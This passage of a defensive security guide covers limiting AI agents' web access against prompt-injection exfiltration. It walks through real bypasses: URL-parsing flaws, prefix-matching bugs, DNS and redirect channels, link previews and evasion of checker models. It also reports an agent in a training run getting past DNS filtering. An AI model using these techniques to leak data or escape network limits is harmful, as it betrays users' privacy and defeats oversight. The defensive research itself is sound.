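| Can a stranger get a page or host name of their own there? | Cloud providers, shared hosting | List the full host name of the one customer the agent needs |
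| Does the host accept uploads with any customer's key? | Anthropic's API, npm, GitHub | Allow only `GET`, or have a proxy attach the operator's key |
| Can someone create a form there and read the answers? | Google Docs, through Google Forms | Refuse the host and supply the documents another way |
| Can outsiders see how often a page or file was requested? | Hugging Face | Refuse the host, or allow only paths without a counter |
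| Could the domain change hands? | Any host, especially one nobody uses now | Record the owner and the expiry date, and check both regularly |

PromptArmor also advises against listing a private individual's website for an agent that handles sensitive data, unless that person has a long public record.

The operator should write down why the agent needs each host and who approved it. Without that record, a later reviewer may hesitate to delete an entry in case something depends on it.

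### Deciding the 12 hosts

Suppose the support assistant's fetch tool sends only `GET` requests, matches exact host names and cannot match paths. It never logs in or adds keys to its requests. The operator checks each host and finds the following.

| Host | Finding | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The company's documentation | Only staff publish, and only the company sees requests | Allow `docs.example.com`, not `*.example.com` |
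| Product A's documentation | The same, at the product's maker | Allow the exact host |
| Product B's documentation | Pages have a feedback box that only the maker reads | Allow the exact host |
| Product C's documentation | The maker keeps it in its own cloud storage bucket | Allow the bucket's full host name |
| Product D's documentation | The same host accepts uploads with any customer's key | Allow, because the tool sends only `GET` and no keys |
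| Product E's documentation | The maker also runs a community site on another subdomain | Allow the documentation host alone |
| Product F's documentation | The maker has moved it, and the old domain expires soon | Allow the new host and drop the old one |
| The company's user forum | Anyone can post, and each thread shows its number of views | Allow once the company hides the view counts |
| The community wiki | Anyone can edit, and page statistics are public | Refuse |
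| The bug-report site | Many projects share the host, and their owners see visitor numbers | Refuse |
| First shared hosting service | Customers can read the access logs for their own pages | Refuse |
| Second shared hosting service | Customers share a host but can ask for a separate one | Refuse until the software maker has its own host name |

Eight hosts remain, counting the forum. An attacker who had posted several threads could read data from their view counts, much as with Hugging Face's download counts. The company runs the forum, so it can remove the counts there, but it cannot do so on the wiki. It should check for them after each update to the forum software, since an update could bring them back.

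A stranger could still post bad advice on the forum, and the assistant might repeat it to a customer. But if the post also includes instructions to send the customer's documents somewhere, the stranger has no obvious way to collect them through any of the eight hosts.

Data can also leave through the assistant's reply. If the chat window displays images, the customer's browser will request them from whatever host the reply names, and the agent's allowlist does not apply to the browser. The company has to restrict images in replies with a separate list, kept as short and current as the agent's.

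## Checking every request against the list

The support assistant now has eight hosts on its list. The fetch tool has to decide whether each URL the model produces leads to one of them. Several software makers treated this check as a one-line text comparison, which left a way around their own allowlists.

One piece of code checks the URL against the list, and then the HTTP client (the component that sends web requests) often parses the same URL again by its own rules. If the two interpret the host differently, an attacker can write a URL that passes the check as `docs.example.com` but makes the client connect to a different host.

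### The check in order

1. Parse the URL with the parser that the HTTP client uses. Refuse anything except `https` on the standard port, and refuse a URL that contains a user name or password.
2. Normalise the host name: use lower case, drop a trailing dot and convert non-Latin letters to their ASCII form.
3. Compare the whole name with the list.
4. Look up the host's network addresses and refuse if any of them is internal.
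5. Connect to an address from that same lookup.
6. If the server redirects the request, go back to step 1 with the new URL.
7. Apply the same rule to the requests that a page or a reply sets off: frames, images, scripts and link previews.

For a tool that only reads pages, the first six steps fit in a short function:

```
function fetch(url):
    repeat up to 5 times:
        u = parse(url)                     # the HTTP client's own parser
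        refuse if u.scheme is not "https" or u.port is not 443
        refuse if u has a user name or password

        host = to_ascii(lower_case(u.host))
        host = remove_trailing_dot(host)
        refuse if host is not in ALLOWED   # the whole name, exactly

        addresses = dns_lookup(host)
        refuse if addresses is empty or any address is not public

        reply = https_get(connect_to = addresses[0], host_name = host,
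                          path = u.path, query = u.query,
                          follow_redirects = no)
        if reply is not a redirect: return reply
        url = join(u, reply.location)      # the new URL may be relative
    refuse                                 # too many redirects
```

The function builds the request from the parsed pieces, so nothing parses the original text again. It connects to a numeric address but also passes the host name to the client, which needs it to verify the site's certificate. Any error, such as a URL that won't parse, should count as a refusal.

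### Finding the host in a URL

A URL may contain a user name and password before the host, separated from it by an `@` sign. Websites once used this for logging in. The text before the sign does not affect which machine receives the request.

Browser Use, an open-source library that lets a language model operate a browser, has a setting called `allowed_domains`. Its check found the host by cutting part of the URL at the first colon. This works when the colon introduces a port number, but in a URL with login details, the first colon comes after the user name. As Positive Technologies' *PT-2025-18957 · Browsers · Browsers* (2025) explains, an attacker could use a listed domain as the user name, and the check would approve a URL that led to a different host. Researchers at ARIMLABS.AI found the flaw by reading the source code, according to GitLab's *CVE-2025-47241* (2025).

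The flaw affects versions before 0.1.45. Positive Technologies rates it critical, at 9.3 out of 10, while Tenable's *CVE-2025-47241* lists it as medium. The potential harm depends on where the agent runs, because the bypass also exposes internal services to an agent inside a company's network.

Operators should update the library, and anyone writing a similar check should use the client's own URL parser, since even two good parsers can interpret odd input, such as backslashes or a second `@` sign, differently. Refusing all URLs that contain login details has almost no downside, because documentation pages don't need them.

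*Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) describes how Claude Code's fetch tool removes credentials from a URL, changes `http` to `https` and limits the URL to about 2,000 characters, all before it checks the domain. Removing the credentials is as safe as refusing the request if the client then opens the cleaned URL.

A length limit also slows exfiltration. The web fetch tool in Anthropic's API refuses URLs longer than 250 characters, so each request can carry only a little data, though a password or an access key would still fit.

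### Comparing names

Domain names can contain letters from any script, but DNS (the Domain Name System), which looks them up, normally works with ASCII. Software therefore converts a name with other letters into an ASCII form that begins with `xn--`. A Cyrillic "а" and a Latin "a" look identical on screen but produce different names after conversion.

Anthropic's documentation for the web fetch tool warns that such look-alikes can get past a domain filter. It recommends using ASCII names where possible, testing the filter with look-alikes and checking the list regularly for suspicious characters. It cites no attack that worked this way.

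An exact comparison after the conversion rejects a look-alike because its name isn't on the allowlist. People are easier to fool, and an administrator may paste a look-alike into the list, or a programmer may approve one when the agent asks to open a new site. The fix is to show the ASCII form wherever a person reads or approves a host name. The support assistant's eight hosts all have ASCII names, so its software can also reject any list entry that contains a non-ASCII character.

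Anthropic points out that parsers may also convert unusual characters differently. One library might turn a wide Latin letter into the ordinary letter while another leaves it alone. Converting the host name once and giving the client the converted name removes that difference.

`docs.example.com.`, with a trailing dot, is the same host as `docs.example.com`. Docker's fetch tool strips the dot so that nobody can use it to evade a blocklist. It does not recognise every way of writing a numeric address, so an address on its blocklist might get through in a different notation. On an allowlist, failing to recognise an equivalent form of an address would block a legitimate page but let nothing extra through.

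Comparing only part of a host name can let an agent reach hosts that are not on the allowlist. Whoever owns `example.com` can create names under it with any text on the left. The owner of `other.example` can therefore create `docs.example.com.other.example`, which begins with the name of the support company's documentation site but has nothing to do with that company.

Claude Code made this mistake with the sites that Anthropic had pre-approved for its web fetch tool. In Praetorian's *The Security Horizon of Agentic AI*, Siddhant Kalgutkar describes noticing that the agent asked permission for some sites and not for others. He took the program apart and found that it used `startsWith()`, which tests only whether one piece of text begins with another. He then set up a server under a name that began with a pre-approved domain, and created a code repository containing planted instructions. Claude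 Code sent data from the test machine to his server without asking permission.

Anthropic acknowledged the report within a day and released a fix soon after. The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2026-24052 Detail* lists versions before 1.0.111 as affected. Other researchers had already found the same function in Anthropic's Filesystem MCP Server, a connector that gives an agent access to chosen folders. There it let an attacker reach files outside those folders if their paths began with the text of a permitted path.

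The fix is to require the host to equal the allowlist entry. If an entry should also cover subdomains, the host must either equal the entry or end with a dot followed by the entry. Without the dot, `badexample.com` would count as a subdomain of `example.com`.

### From the name to the address

An allowlist contains names, but the network delivers traffic to numeric addresses, and the owner of a domain decides which address each name points to. The owner can choose an address inside the operator's own network. Administration pages there may accept any request from a neighbouring machine, and many cloud servers can fetch their own credentials from the internal address `169.254.169.254`. Tricking a server into making such a request is called server-side request forgery.

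By default, Docker's fetch tool refuses to connect to internal addresses, even when a listed name points to one. An agent that may open any site needs this check, because any website owner could point a domain at an internal address. With an exact allowlist, the attacker needs control of a listed domain, perhaps an expired one like Salesforce's. The check is still worth including because it takes only a few lines of code.

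The address check fails if the client looks up the name again before connecting. The domain's owner can supply a public address for the check and an internal one a moment later, an attack called DNS rebinding. To prevent this, the client must connect to the address the software just checked. Docker's tool also prevents it by checking the address as it connects.

That protection has a gap when Docker Desktop is running. The tool may then send requests for Docker's own domains through Docker Desktop's proxy, which chooses the address itself, so the tool's check does not apply. Any operator who places a proxy between the tool and the web has the same problem and should move the address check into the proxy.

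The function compares the name with the list before looking it up, because the lookup itself can leak data. The query usually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls, so the owner can receive any private data in the name even if the agent never opens a page.

*ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (Check Point Research, 2026) describes an open route to the public internet from the isolated environment where ChatGPT runs code. One malicious prompt could make an ordinary conversation leak the user's messages and uploaded files. The Hacker News (2026) identifies the route as DNS and reports that OpenAI closed it on 20 February 2026 and that there is no evidence anyone exploited it.

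The environment that runs an agent's code should not be able to look up outside hostnames. It can pass each hostname to a proxy, which looks it up only after checking it against the list. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* reports that an agent in an OpenAI training run got past DNS filtering in September 2026, and that the company then added two independent layers of blocking and restricted DNS queries to a limited list.

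### Redirects

A server can redirect a request to another URL. Most HTTP clients follow redirects automatically, so checking only the first URL leaves the final URL unchecked. An attacker then only needs a listed host that redirects visitors to a site the attacker chooses. Link shorteners do this, as do many click-tracking pages.

ChatGPT had this flaw in a check called `url_safe`, which examines links and images before the user sees them. Researchers at the security company Tenable noticed that every address on bing.com passed. Bing's search results are bing.com links that redirect to other sites, so any website in Bing's index also had an address that passed the check. Tenable's *OpenAI ChatGPT url_safe Mechanism Bypass* reports that images from the researchers' own sites loaded successfully this way.

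An image request can leak data, as in the Salesforce flaw. Bing's links were fixed, so an injection could not add anything to them, but the researchers still got data out by preparing a set of links in advance and having the reply load particular ones. Forbidding an agent to change URLs is therefore not enough if it can choose among many that an attacker controls.

Tenable reported the flaw to OpenAI in December 2024, and OpenAI had not fixed it when the advisory came out. Tenable's *HackedGPT*, published in November 2025, covers this flaw and six other vulnerabilities and techniques. It says that Tenable worked with OpenAI to fix some of them, but that several still worked in ChatGPT with GPT-5.

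To close the gap, the software should turn off automatic redirects and run the whole check on each new URL, as the function above does. Docker's tool compares each redirect target with the same list. It also drops the operator's headers when a redirect leads to a different host, so a password meant for one site isn't sent to another.

Some legitimate redirects will fail as a result. If the maker of Product B moves its documentation to a new host, the assistant will lose access until the operator reviews that host and adds it. The tool should log the host each time it refuses a request, so the operator can find out why the answers about Product B got worse.

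### Requests that other software makes

A fetch tool makes one request at a time, but a browser makes dozens for a single page, including requests for images, frames and scripts. A script can also send the browser to another page without a server redirect. A check in the tool that opens pages applies only to the first request.

The operator can have the browser pause each request and check it against the list, or send all the browser's traffic through a proxy that does the check. Libraries that control browsers may handle some traffic separately, such as WebSockets (connections that stay open in both directions) and requests from background scripts. An operator who relies on one of these libraries should confirm that it covers both, or block them. Some pages will lose styling or menus that they load from unlisted hosts, but the text of a documentation page usually still appears.

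Requests can also start after the agent has finished. When someone posts a link in Slack or Telegram, the app may fetch the page to show a title and a thumbnail. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* describes how an attacker can use these previews to steal data. An injected instruction can cause the agent to write a link to the attacker's site with private data in the address, and the app then opens the link immediately, without the click that would be needed if previews were off.

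PromptArmor found that OpenClaw, an agent people talk to through messaging apps, was exposed in its default Telegram setup. Setting `linkPreview` to `false` in its Telegram configuration stops the leak.

Embrace The Red's *Security Advisory* describes a similar flaw in Anthropic's Slack connector. A developer asks Claude Code to analyse a source file that contains instructions in invisible characters. The agent reads a file of secrets and posts a link containing them to Slack, which expands the link. If the link is to an image, Slack's own systems make several requests.

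Those requests bypass the agent's allowlist, just as image requests from a customer's browser do. The operator must turn off previews for every message the agent posts. If the app has no such setting, the software should remove unlisted links from the reply before sending it. Showing the address as plain text may not help, because many apps turn any address into a link. PromptArmor would like messaging apps to offer preview settings for individual chats, so developers could create channels that are safe for agents.

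If a customer connects the support assistant to Slack, the company needs to review that connection as a new route by which data could leave, even though the assistant's allowlist still contains the same eight hosts.

### Where to enforce the list

| Place | What it covers | What escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Nothing reliably | Any request that an injection persuades the model to make |
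| Tool code | Requests from that one tool, with the full URL | Shell commands, other tools, content that a browser loads by itself |
| Browser | Pages, redirects, frames, images and scripts in that browser | Shell commands and other tools |
| Network proxy | All traffic from the machine or sandbox, if no other way out exists | Requests from other companies' servers, and usually the details of encrypted requests |

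An instruction in the prompt leaves the decision to the model the attacker is trying to persuade. In NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, a team that tests agents by attacking them reports that a warning in the system prompt was the protection it met most often. Some operators had added a second model to check the first one's inputs or outputs. The testers got past such protections by claiming to be administrators or to be debugging the system, for example.

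Retrying also favours the attacker. If the model obeys the instruction 99 times out of 100 and each attempt is independent, the attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A program that compares two host names gives the same answer every time, however persuasive the page is.

Tool code is a good place for detailed rules because the tool has the full URL and can check the path, length and request method. But the check covers only that tool. Shell commands bypass it, as they bypass the rules for Claude Code's web fetch tool. Requests from a tool added later, say to summarise PDFs, also bypass it unless that tool includes the check.

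Limiting the shell to a few harmless commands is difficult. NVIDIA warns that allowing `pytest`, which runs a project's tests, or `npm install`, which installs packages, amounts to allowing any command when an attacker can influence the files or packages involved. Even an agent without a shell can sometimes run code by writing to a configuration file that another program later executes.

A proxy avoids this problem if the operating system blocks every other way out. The sandbox for Claude Code's shell commands has a single connection to the outside, which leads to a proxy running beyond the agent's reach. According to Anthropic's documentation, the limits apply to every script and program that a command starts. Docker's sandboxes also send all outbound traffic through an HTTP proxy and block raw connections over other protocols.

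A strict limit on outgoing traffic kept NVIDIA's testers from connecting directly to the agent's machine, so they had to do everything through the conversation, which was slower and less reliable. They still obtained several credentials because the agent repeated them in the chat. The network rules worked as intended, but the credentials should not have been where the agent could read them.

A proxy that does not decrypt traffic can also misidentify the host. Large delivery networks serve many websites from the same machines, so a program can sometimes name a listed site when it connects and a different one inside the encrypted request. This is called domain fronting, and Anthropic and Docker warn about it. An operator can install a proxy that decrypts the traffic and compares the two names, or avoid listing sites on networks that permit the mismatch.

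A proxy around the operator's machines can't control which pages a tool opens if the tool runs on another company's servers. Anthropic, for example, runs its API's web fetch tool on its own servers, so the operator has to pass the allowlist to Anthropic with each request.

The support assistant has no shell and no browser, so a correct check in its fetch tool covers all its web requests today. The company should still add a proxy, because a developer may later give the assistant another tool without thinking about the list. The proxy and the fetch tool should read the same file of host names, so that nobody updates one list and forgets the other.

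The fetch tool should also run in its own process. The assistant's main program has to reach the document store and possibly an outside company's model, and if the two programs shared one set of proxy rules, the fetch tool could reach those destinations too. The fetch tool itself needs access only to the eight hosts.

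## Allowing exact public URLs or task-related sites instead

A fixed list suits the support assistant because the company knows in advance which eight hosts it needs. Makers of general assistants and of agents that work in a user's own browser cannot know this, since the next request may concern any site on the web. Some of these products check the whole URL instead of the host, and others choose a few sites for each task. Researchers have also built systems that track data as an agent moves it between sites.

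### Checking whether the exact URL is public

In *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), OpenAI gives two reasons for not relying on a list of trusted sites. A listed site may redirect the agent elsewhere, and a strict list produces so many warnings that people learn to click through them.

ChatGPT therefore checks the full URL. OpenAI runs a crawler that collects public pages much as a search engine does and has no access to conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads a URL on its own, the software checks whether the crawler has recorded that exact URL. If it has, the agent may load the page or image. If not, the software either tells the agent to try another site or warns the user that the link may contain information from the conversation.

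A URL that a crawler found on the public web is unlikely to contain anything from a private conversation. If an injection tells the agent to add the user's email address to the end of an attacker's URL, the crawler has no record of the resulting URL because nobody has published it, so the agent cannot load it unnoticed. Because the rule checks the whole URL and not just the host, it would also catch data written into a URL on a respectable host, such as a link that fills in a Google Forms answer, which a host allowlist lets through.

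OpenAI claims only that the check prevents an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself. The page may still contain false information or instructions for the model. An attacker's blog post also has a public URL, so an agent that relies on this rule alone is still exposed to prompt injection from the whole open web.

The check also protects only the products that use it. Johann Rehberger reported in early 2023 that ChatGPT could leak data by loading an image. In Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*, he recalls that OpenAI added its first URL check that December but left it out of the macOS and iOS apps. He also found ways around the check, and OpenAI strengthened it around August 2025. He still worries that a developer who has never heard of the check will build a feature without it. A reviewer should test each app and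 each feature that can load a link or an image, because a pass in one is little evidence that the others are safe.

### What an agent can reveal by choosing a page

Even when every URL is public, the agent's choice among them can carry information. If an injection assigns a meaning to each of several ordinary pages, the owner of those pages can read a message from the order in which the agent opens them. Rehberger described this in 2023, and he reports that OpenAI acknowledges it in its technical paper on the new check. Tenable's researchers used a similar method with the Bing links they had prepared in advance.

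Each request reveals little. A choice among 36 pages, one for each letter and digit, conveys a single character, or about 5 bits, and a choice among 1,000 pages conveys about 10 bits. Copying out a 2,500-character document one character at a time would take 2,500 requests, which a monitoring system should notice. But a six-digit code takes only six requests, and the answer to a yes-or-no question, such as whether a customer is behind on payments, takes one.

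Rehberger suggests two fixes. The software could keep each response for a few minutes and reuse it, or it could refuse to open the same URL twice in one session. Either way, a repeated character would produce no second request, so the attacker would receive a message with gaps. He had not tested whether ChatGPT already does either, and he expects small leaks to remain. An attacker with thousands of pages in the index would have less need to repeat one. Limiting how many pages the agent may open in one task would restrict the leak more directly, but it would cut off some long research tasks.

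Serving the crawler's stored copy instead of the live page closes this route completely, because the site's server receives no request. ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode works this way. With stored copies, the agent reads slightly old pages and cannot open any that the crawler missed.

### URLs that are already in the conversation

Anthropic's web fetch tool opens only URLs already in the conversation, a rule that requires no crawler. An agent can therefore open a page that no crawler has visited, such as one published an hour ago, if the user has supplied the link.

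Links in tool results are also allowed, so an attacker could send a support ticket full of links and learn information from which one the agent fetches, without first getting the pages into a public index. A developer can strip links from retrieved documents before the model reads them, in addition to setting a domain list.

Neither URL rule checks whether the site is related to the agent's task. An agent asked to compare laptops may open public pages on any subject, even in a browser where the user is logged in to a bank.

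### Choosing sites for each task

Browsers prevent a script on one origin from reading data from another. An agent that can read and click on every site undoes this separation once a prompt injection has taken control of it. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes Agent Origin Sets, Google's response to this problem for the Gemini agent in Chrome. Agent Origin Sets limit the agent to origins that are relevant to the task or that the user has chosen to share.

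Chrome's design gives each session two sets of origins: read-only origins, which the agent may read, and read-writable origins, where it may also click and type. If a user asks the agent to order the ingredients for a recipe, the recipe site could be read-only and the grocery shop read-writable. Information from either site could then go only to the shop. If the user's email is in neither set, the agent cannot read it, even if the recipe page contains instructions to do so.

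In Chrome, the model that plans the task proposes origins, and a separate gating function decides which of them are relevant. The gating function never sees untrusted page content, so an injection cannot reach it directly. When the planning model tries to move to a new origin, Chrome first checks the move with a version of its User Alignment Critic, another Gemini model that sees only a short description of the proposed action and approves or rejects it. Chrome runs the same check when a page tries to send the agent to a new origin. Chrome also requires any URL the model writes itself to be a known public URL, which combines the limit to task-related sites with a rule like OpenAI's.

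Chrome also hides any frame whose origin is not in the sets, so an advertisement in such a frame would never reach the model, even if a person could see it on the page. Comments and reviews usually come from the site's own origin, so the model still reads them.

In one *MUZZLE* attack, the agent deleted the user's forum account during a task on the code-hosting site. A gating function based only on the user's request would have had no basis for admitting the forum. Origin sets could not have stopped the scam link in another *MUZZLE* attack, because replying to forum posts requires the forum to be read-writable. For harm of this kind, Chrome relies on the critic, on a classifier that looks for injections on each page, and on the user. The agent asks for confirmation before it opens a banking or medical site, signs in with a saved password, makes a purchase or sends a message.

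Google first shipped a simpler version of this design that tracked only the read-writable set, so it did not separate sites the agent may read from sites where it may also act. Parker says Google needed to see how the limits affected real tasks before tuning them, and gives no date for the full version. Google has since released Chrome Auto Browse, which Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, list among the browser agents exposed to injections. Anyone responsible for a Chrome deployment should test what the current agent can read and where it can click, rather than relying on the published design.

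Google tests the defences with automatically generated malicious sites and offers up to $20,000 for reports of serious breaches. Parker does not publish success rates, so outsiders cannot tell how often the gating function allows an unnecessary site or blocks a necessary one.

### Limiting actions within a site

*ceLLMate* restricts an agent more narrowly, to particular actions on each site. Rules about clicks are hard to write, because a click at the same point on the screen can open an email or delete it. Agents can also easily get around rules about navigation. When the researchers forbade an agent to go straight to Hacker News, it searched for the site on DuckDuckGo and clicked the result. *ceLLMate* instead checks the HTTP requests that the browser sends, because almost every action that changes something on a website results in one.

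In this design, each website publishes an agent sitemap, a file that maps requests to actions, such as viewing a shopping cart or placing an order. The site or another trusted party writes policies that allow or forbid those actions. A policy can include conditions, such as a maximum price of $50. It may also need to limit the number of orders, because otherwise an agent could place two for $49 each.

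When a task starts, a language model reads the user's request and the policy descriptions, but no web content. It picks the smallest set of policies that would allow the task, and the user confirms the choice. A browser extension then blocks every request that the chosen policies do not cover.

The researchers tested the blocking with a script for each of the 12 attacker goals in WASP that involve GitLab. The scripts carried out the attacks directly, as if an attacker had complete control of the agent, while the policies permitted only reading and writing issues. The extension blocked all 12, including the automatic notification from GitLab's server, which the agent's host allowlist does not cover.

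That result covers two user tasks on one site, and every attack needed an action that the policies forbade. The extension does not check what a comment contains, so if a policy lets the agent comment on issues, an injection could still make the agent publish a secret there.

In the study, three models chose the right policies in 94% to 100% of cases across 209 shopping, travel and code-hosting tasks, depending on the model and the kind of task. On shopping tasks that also required a value such as a price limit, they got both the policies and the values right in 81% to 97% of cases. A wrong choice can block the task or give the agent more freedom than it needs. These rates are the closest measure of how many tasks an agent completes under these limits, because the study gives no overall figure. Loading pages took 7.25% to 15% longer, depending on the size of the sitemap.

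The larger obstacle is adoption, because every site would need its own sitemap. The researchers wrote GitLab's by hand, covering 51 functions. If a sitemap omits an action, the user has only the protection that existed before.

### Following data between origins

An agent can carry data from one site to another despite the browser's same-origin policy, because it keeps its own record of the session. For example, it can read an order confirmation on a shopping site and then type the details into a form on another site, which the browser treats as ordinary typing. *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOPBench, a benchmark that measures how often this happens without the user's approval.

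In most of the tests, the agent first handled private data on one site, such as a bank or an airline. It then did a harmless task on a copy of X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit or Google Forms, where an injection told it to write the private data into the page. The researchers tested five browser agents with several models. For the open-source browser BrowserOS with GPT-5.4, handwritten injections got the agent to put personnel data into a Reddit comment in 3% of runs. With Google Forms, they succeeded in every run for nine of the ten kinds of data. An attacker can own a whole form but only part of a Reddit page, which may explain some of the difference. The commercial agents Perplexity Comet and ChatGPT Atlas also leaked data, but three runs per combination are too few for a reliable rate.

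Data also crossed origins without any attacker. The researchers put a page with private data in a frame inside another site's page, then asked the agent to summarise everything and write the summary into a text box. The agent copied the private data in every run. Hiding unrelated frames, as Chrome's design does, would prevent this. The researchers saw no such leak when the agent visited the two pages one after the other with no injection.

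The SOPGuard defence labels every piece of data the agent reads with its origin. When the agent writes text into a page, SOPGuard compares the origins of that text with the origin of the page. If they differ, it pauses and asks the user to approve or refuse.

The difficult part is tracing text that the agent has rewritten. If the agent has visited ten sites, a summary may draw on one or several of them. Assuming it drew on all ten would mean interrupting the user constantly, so SOPGuard asks the model which sources it used. GPT-5.4 and o3 named nearly the right set of origins, with an average overlap of at least 0.955, where 1 is a perfect match. Asking the model means the defence depends partly on a model that has read the attacker's text, but injections also designed to mislead the tracing raised the attack success rate only slightly.

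SOPGuard otherwise reduced unapproved transfers in SOPBench from the rates above to zero. The agent's scores on four sets of ordinary tasks did not change by a statistically significant amount, and runs took 2.07% to 5.79% longer. Scanning pages for injections was a poor substitute, since none of the five detectors that Wang and colleagues tried had low rates of both missed attacks and false alarms.

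### Two cases that an origin check gets wrong

Zero violations of the same-origin policy does not mean zero harm. Zverev and colleagues demonstrate this with two cases, each run 25 times.

A user asks the agent to check whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. The agent finds the offer on a deals site, then has to type the product's name into a shopping search engine to look up the regular price. The task requires this transfer between origins, and it is safe because it contains no private data. SOPGuard still asked the user for approval in all 25 runs, 33 times in total.

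An attacker sends the user a direct message on a social network, with an injection that tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into the user's public profile on the same network. The data never leaves the origin, so SOPGuard did not ask for approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

An origin is too broad a unit for this purpose because one site can hold both a bank statement and a public comment page. Host allowlists have the same limitation, and so do Chrome's origin sets, except where the critic or a confirmation intervenes.

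SPIDES divides the page into parts. The user lists the origins whose operators they trust, and the design assumes that the user has accounts only there. Those operators label the parts of their own pages to show whether they vouch for the content and which origins may receive it. A shop might mark its product descriptions as trusted and public, its customer reviews as untrusted, and a saved card number as readable only by the user and the shop. The software treats everything from an unlisted origin as untrusted and public.

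Before the model reads a page, the software replaces the untrusted and private parts with placeholders. The agent can pass a placeholder on without seeing what it stands for. It can also send the content to another model without tools, for example to summarise a review. The agent can ask to read the content itself if it needs to, but from then on the software assumes that the content may have influenced everything the agent does.

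Two rules use these labels:

- An agent that has read untrusted text needs the user's approval before it clicks, submits a form or navigates on a trusted site, because any of these could use the user's account.
- An agent that has read untrusted text also needs approval before it sends private data to an origin that the label does not permit. If it has read only trusted text, it may send the data anywhere, on the assumption that the transfer serves the user's own request.

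The speaker task therefore needed no approval in 21 of the 25 runs. In the other four, SPIDES requested approval for reasons unrelated to crossing origins. In the social network case, the agent could type the email address into the profile form, since both belong to the same origin. It could not click the button that saves the change, because it had read the attacker's message. SPIDES prevented all 25 disclosures.

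### How SPIDES performed

Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on a closed network of 28 websites. The tests had 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. In the 50 attacks that planted instructions, the researchers assumed that the model would obey any injection it read, so the test software replaced the model's next steps with the attacker's as soon as the injection reached it. In the other six, the attacker planted false data that the agent needed for a decision, and the model chose its own response.

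None of the attacks succeeded against SPIDES, while 53.2% to 73.2% succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. This is consistent with the zero that Wang and colleagues reported, because SOPBench counts only data that crosses from one origin to another. The newer test also includes leaks within one site and unwanted actions such as purchases.

The zero for SPIDES follows from its rules and holds only under their assumptions. In the tests, the websites had correct labels, and a simulated user approved every harmless request and refused every harmful one. SPIDES asked for approval an average of 1.84 times per completed task, compared with 0.22 for SOPGuard, so a careless user would weaken it more often.

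With SPIDES, the share of ordinary tasks completed, combined across the study's two kinds of task, fell from about 91% to 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from about 88% to 77% for GPT-5.6 Terra. It rose from about 58% to 67% for Claude Opus 5.5. Without SPIDES, safety classifiers run by Claude's provider had refused some tasks with attached credentials or phishing messages, and the placeholders kept that material away from the main model. The estimated price of running a task roughly doubled, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

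SPIDES needs website operators to label their pages, which they have not yet done. Zverev and colleagues compare the work to adding accessibility information, which many sites already provide. A wrong label can expose private data or let an attacker's text count as trusted. The labels also identify origins rather than people, so if a site lets users message each other, the rule about permitted destinations would not stop private data from going to the wrong person.

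### Checking where a value came from

Many agents act through named tools, such as one that sends an email or transfers money, rather than through a browser. The harm from an attack on such an agent often depends on one value, such as the recipient's address or the account number. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) restricts which sources may supply those values.

When an operator installs ROPE, it lists the tools that change something or send data out. It also marks their sensitive parameters and gives each a default rule. At the start of a task, a language model reads the user's request, but no outside content, and adjusts the rules to fit. Ordinary code then records the source of each text the agent reads and checks each sensitive value before a tool runs. Depending on the rule, the value may have to appear in one of these places:

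- the user's request or account identity;
- content from an authenticated source that the user named, such as an email from a known address;
- the user's own protected records, such as past orders.

Text from an ordinary web page or shared file does not count, however persuasive it is. The code compares whole values for the same reason that a host check must compare whole names.

Adjusting for each task matters because people often leave details out of their requests. In one test, the user asked the agent to download a document that Lily had linked in an email, summarise it and email her the summary. Her address was in her message but not in the request. DRIFT, an older defence that plans from the request alone, guessed an address and sent the summary there. ROPE accepted the address from Lily's authenticated email, and the agent completed the task.

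The main test, AgentDyn, has 60 tasks and 560 attack cases. With ROPE, 0.2% to 0.3% of attacks succeeded across four models. Without a defence, 49.6% succeeded against one of them, GPT-4o-mini. That model completed 46.7% of the tasks without a defence and 36.7% with ROPE, which was twice as many as with DRIFT. At best, a model with ROPE completed 84% as many tasks as it did without a defence. All four models are old by current standards, so the low completion rates may be due more to the models than to ROPE. Automated attackers that kept rewriting their injections did almost no better, because rewording an injection does not change where a value came from.

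Ma and colleagues also examined all 51 attacks that succeeded in their standard tests. In 23 cases, the harm was in the agent's reply to the user, such as recommending a hotel the injection promoted. In 21, the agent sent harmful content to a legitimate recipient, such as a phishing link to a colleague the user had named. In the remaining seven, the user had told the agent to take a sensitive value from text that an attacker could edit.

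That last problem also blocks legitimate tasks. In one, a user asked the agent to pay an electricity bill, and the account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE cannot tell a genuine account number in the bill from a forged one, so it refused the payment. Refusals of this kind accounted for 83 of the 96 failed tasks in which ROPE had blocked something.

The results also depend on which model adjusts the rules. The researchers used Claude Opus 4.8. With three cheaper models, between 1.6% and 5.8% of attacks succeeded. When the researchers stopped those models from loosening the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 15.0% to 18.3% of the tasks. An operator without a strong model for this step has to accept either some successful attacks or a low completion rate.

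### What the support assistant can use

The support assistant only reads pages, so rules about clicks and purchases would add little, but the exact-URL check would help. The company could crawl its eight hosts every night from a machine that holds no customer data, and let the fetch tool open only URLs from that crawl. The host allowlist would still limit whose pages the assistant reads, and the URL check would stop it from sending a customer's data in the URL of a page on a listed host, such as a search page whose logs someone else can read.

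The company could go further and give the assistant the stored copies from the crawl. The assistant would send no requests to any site, so it could no longer leak information through the forum's view counts. New forum threads and corrections to the documentation would reach customers up to a day late, which is probably acceptable for most questions about failed imports.

Choosing sites for each question would reduce the number of people who can write to the assistant. A small program could read the employee's question and the customer's list of connected products, then allow access only to the relevant documentation. A question about Product B would need two hosts, the company's own and Product B's. The program must not read support tickets, because a stranger could then influence its choice by submitting one.

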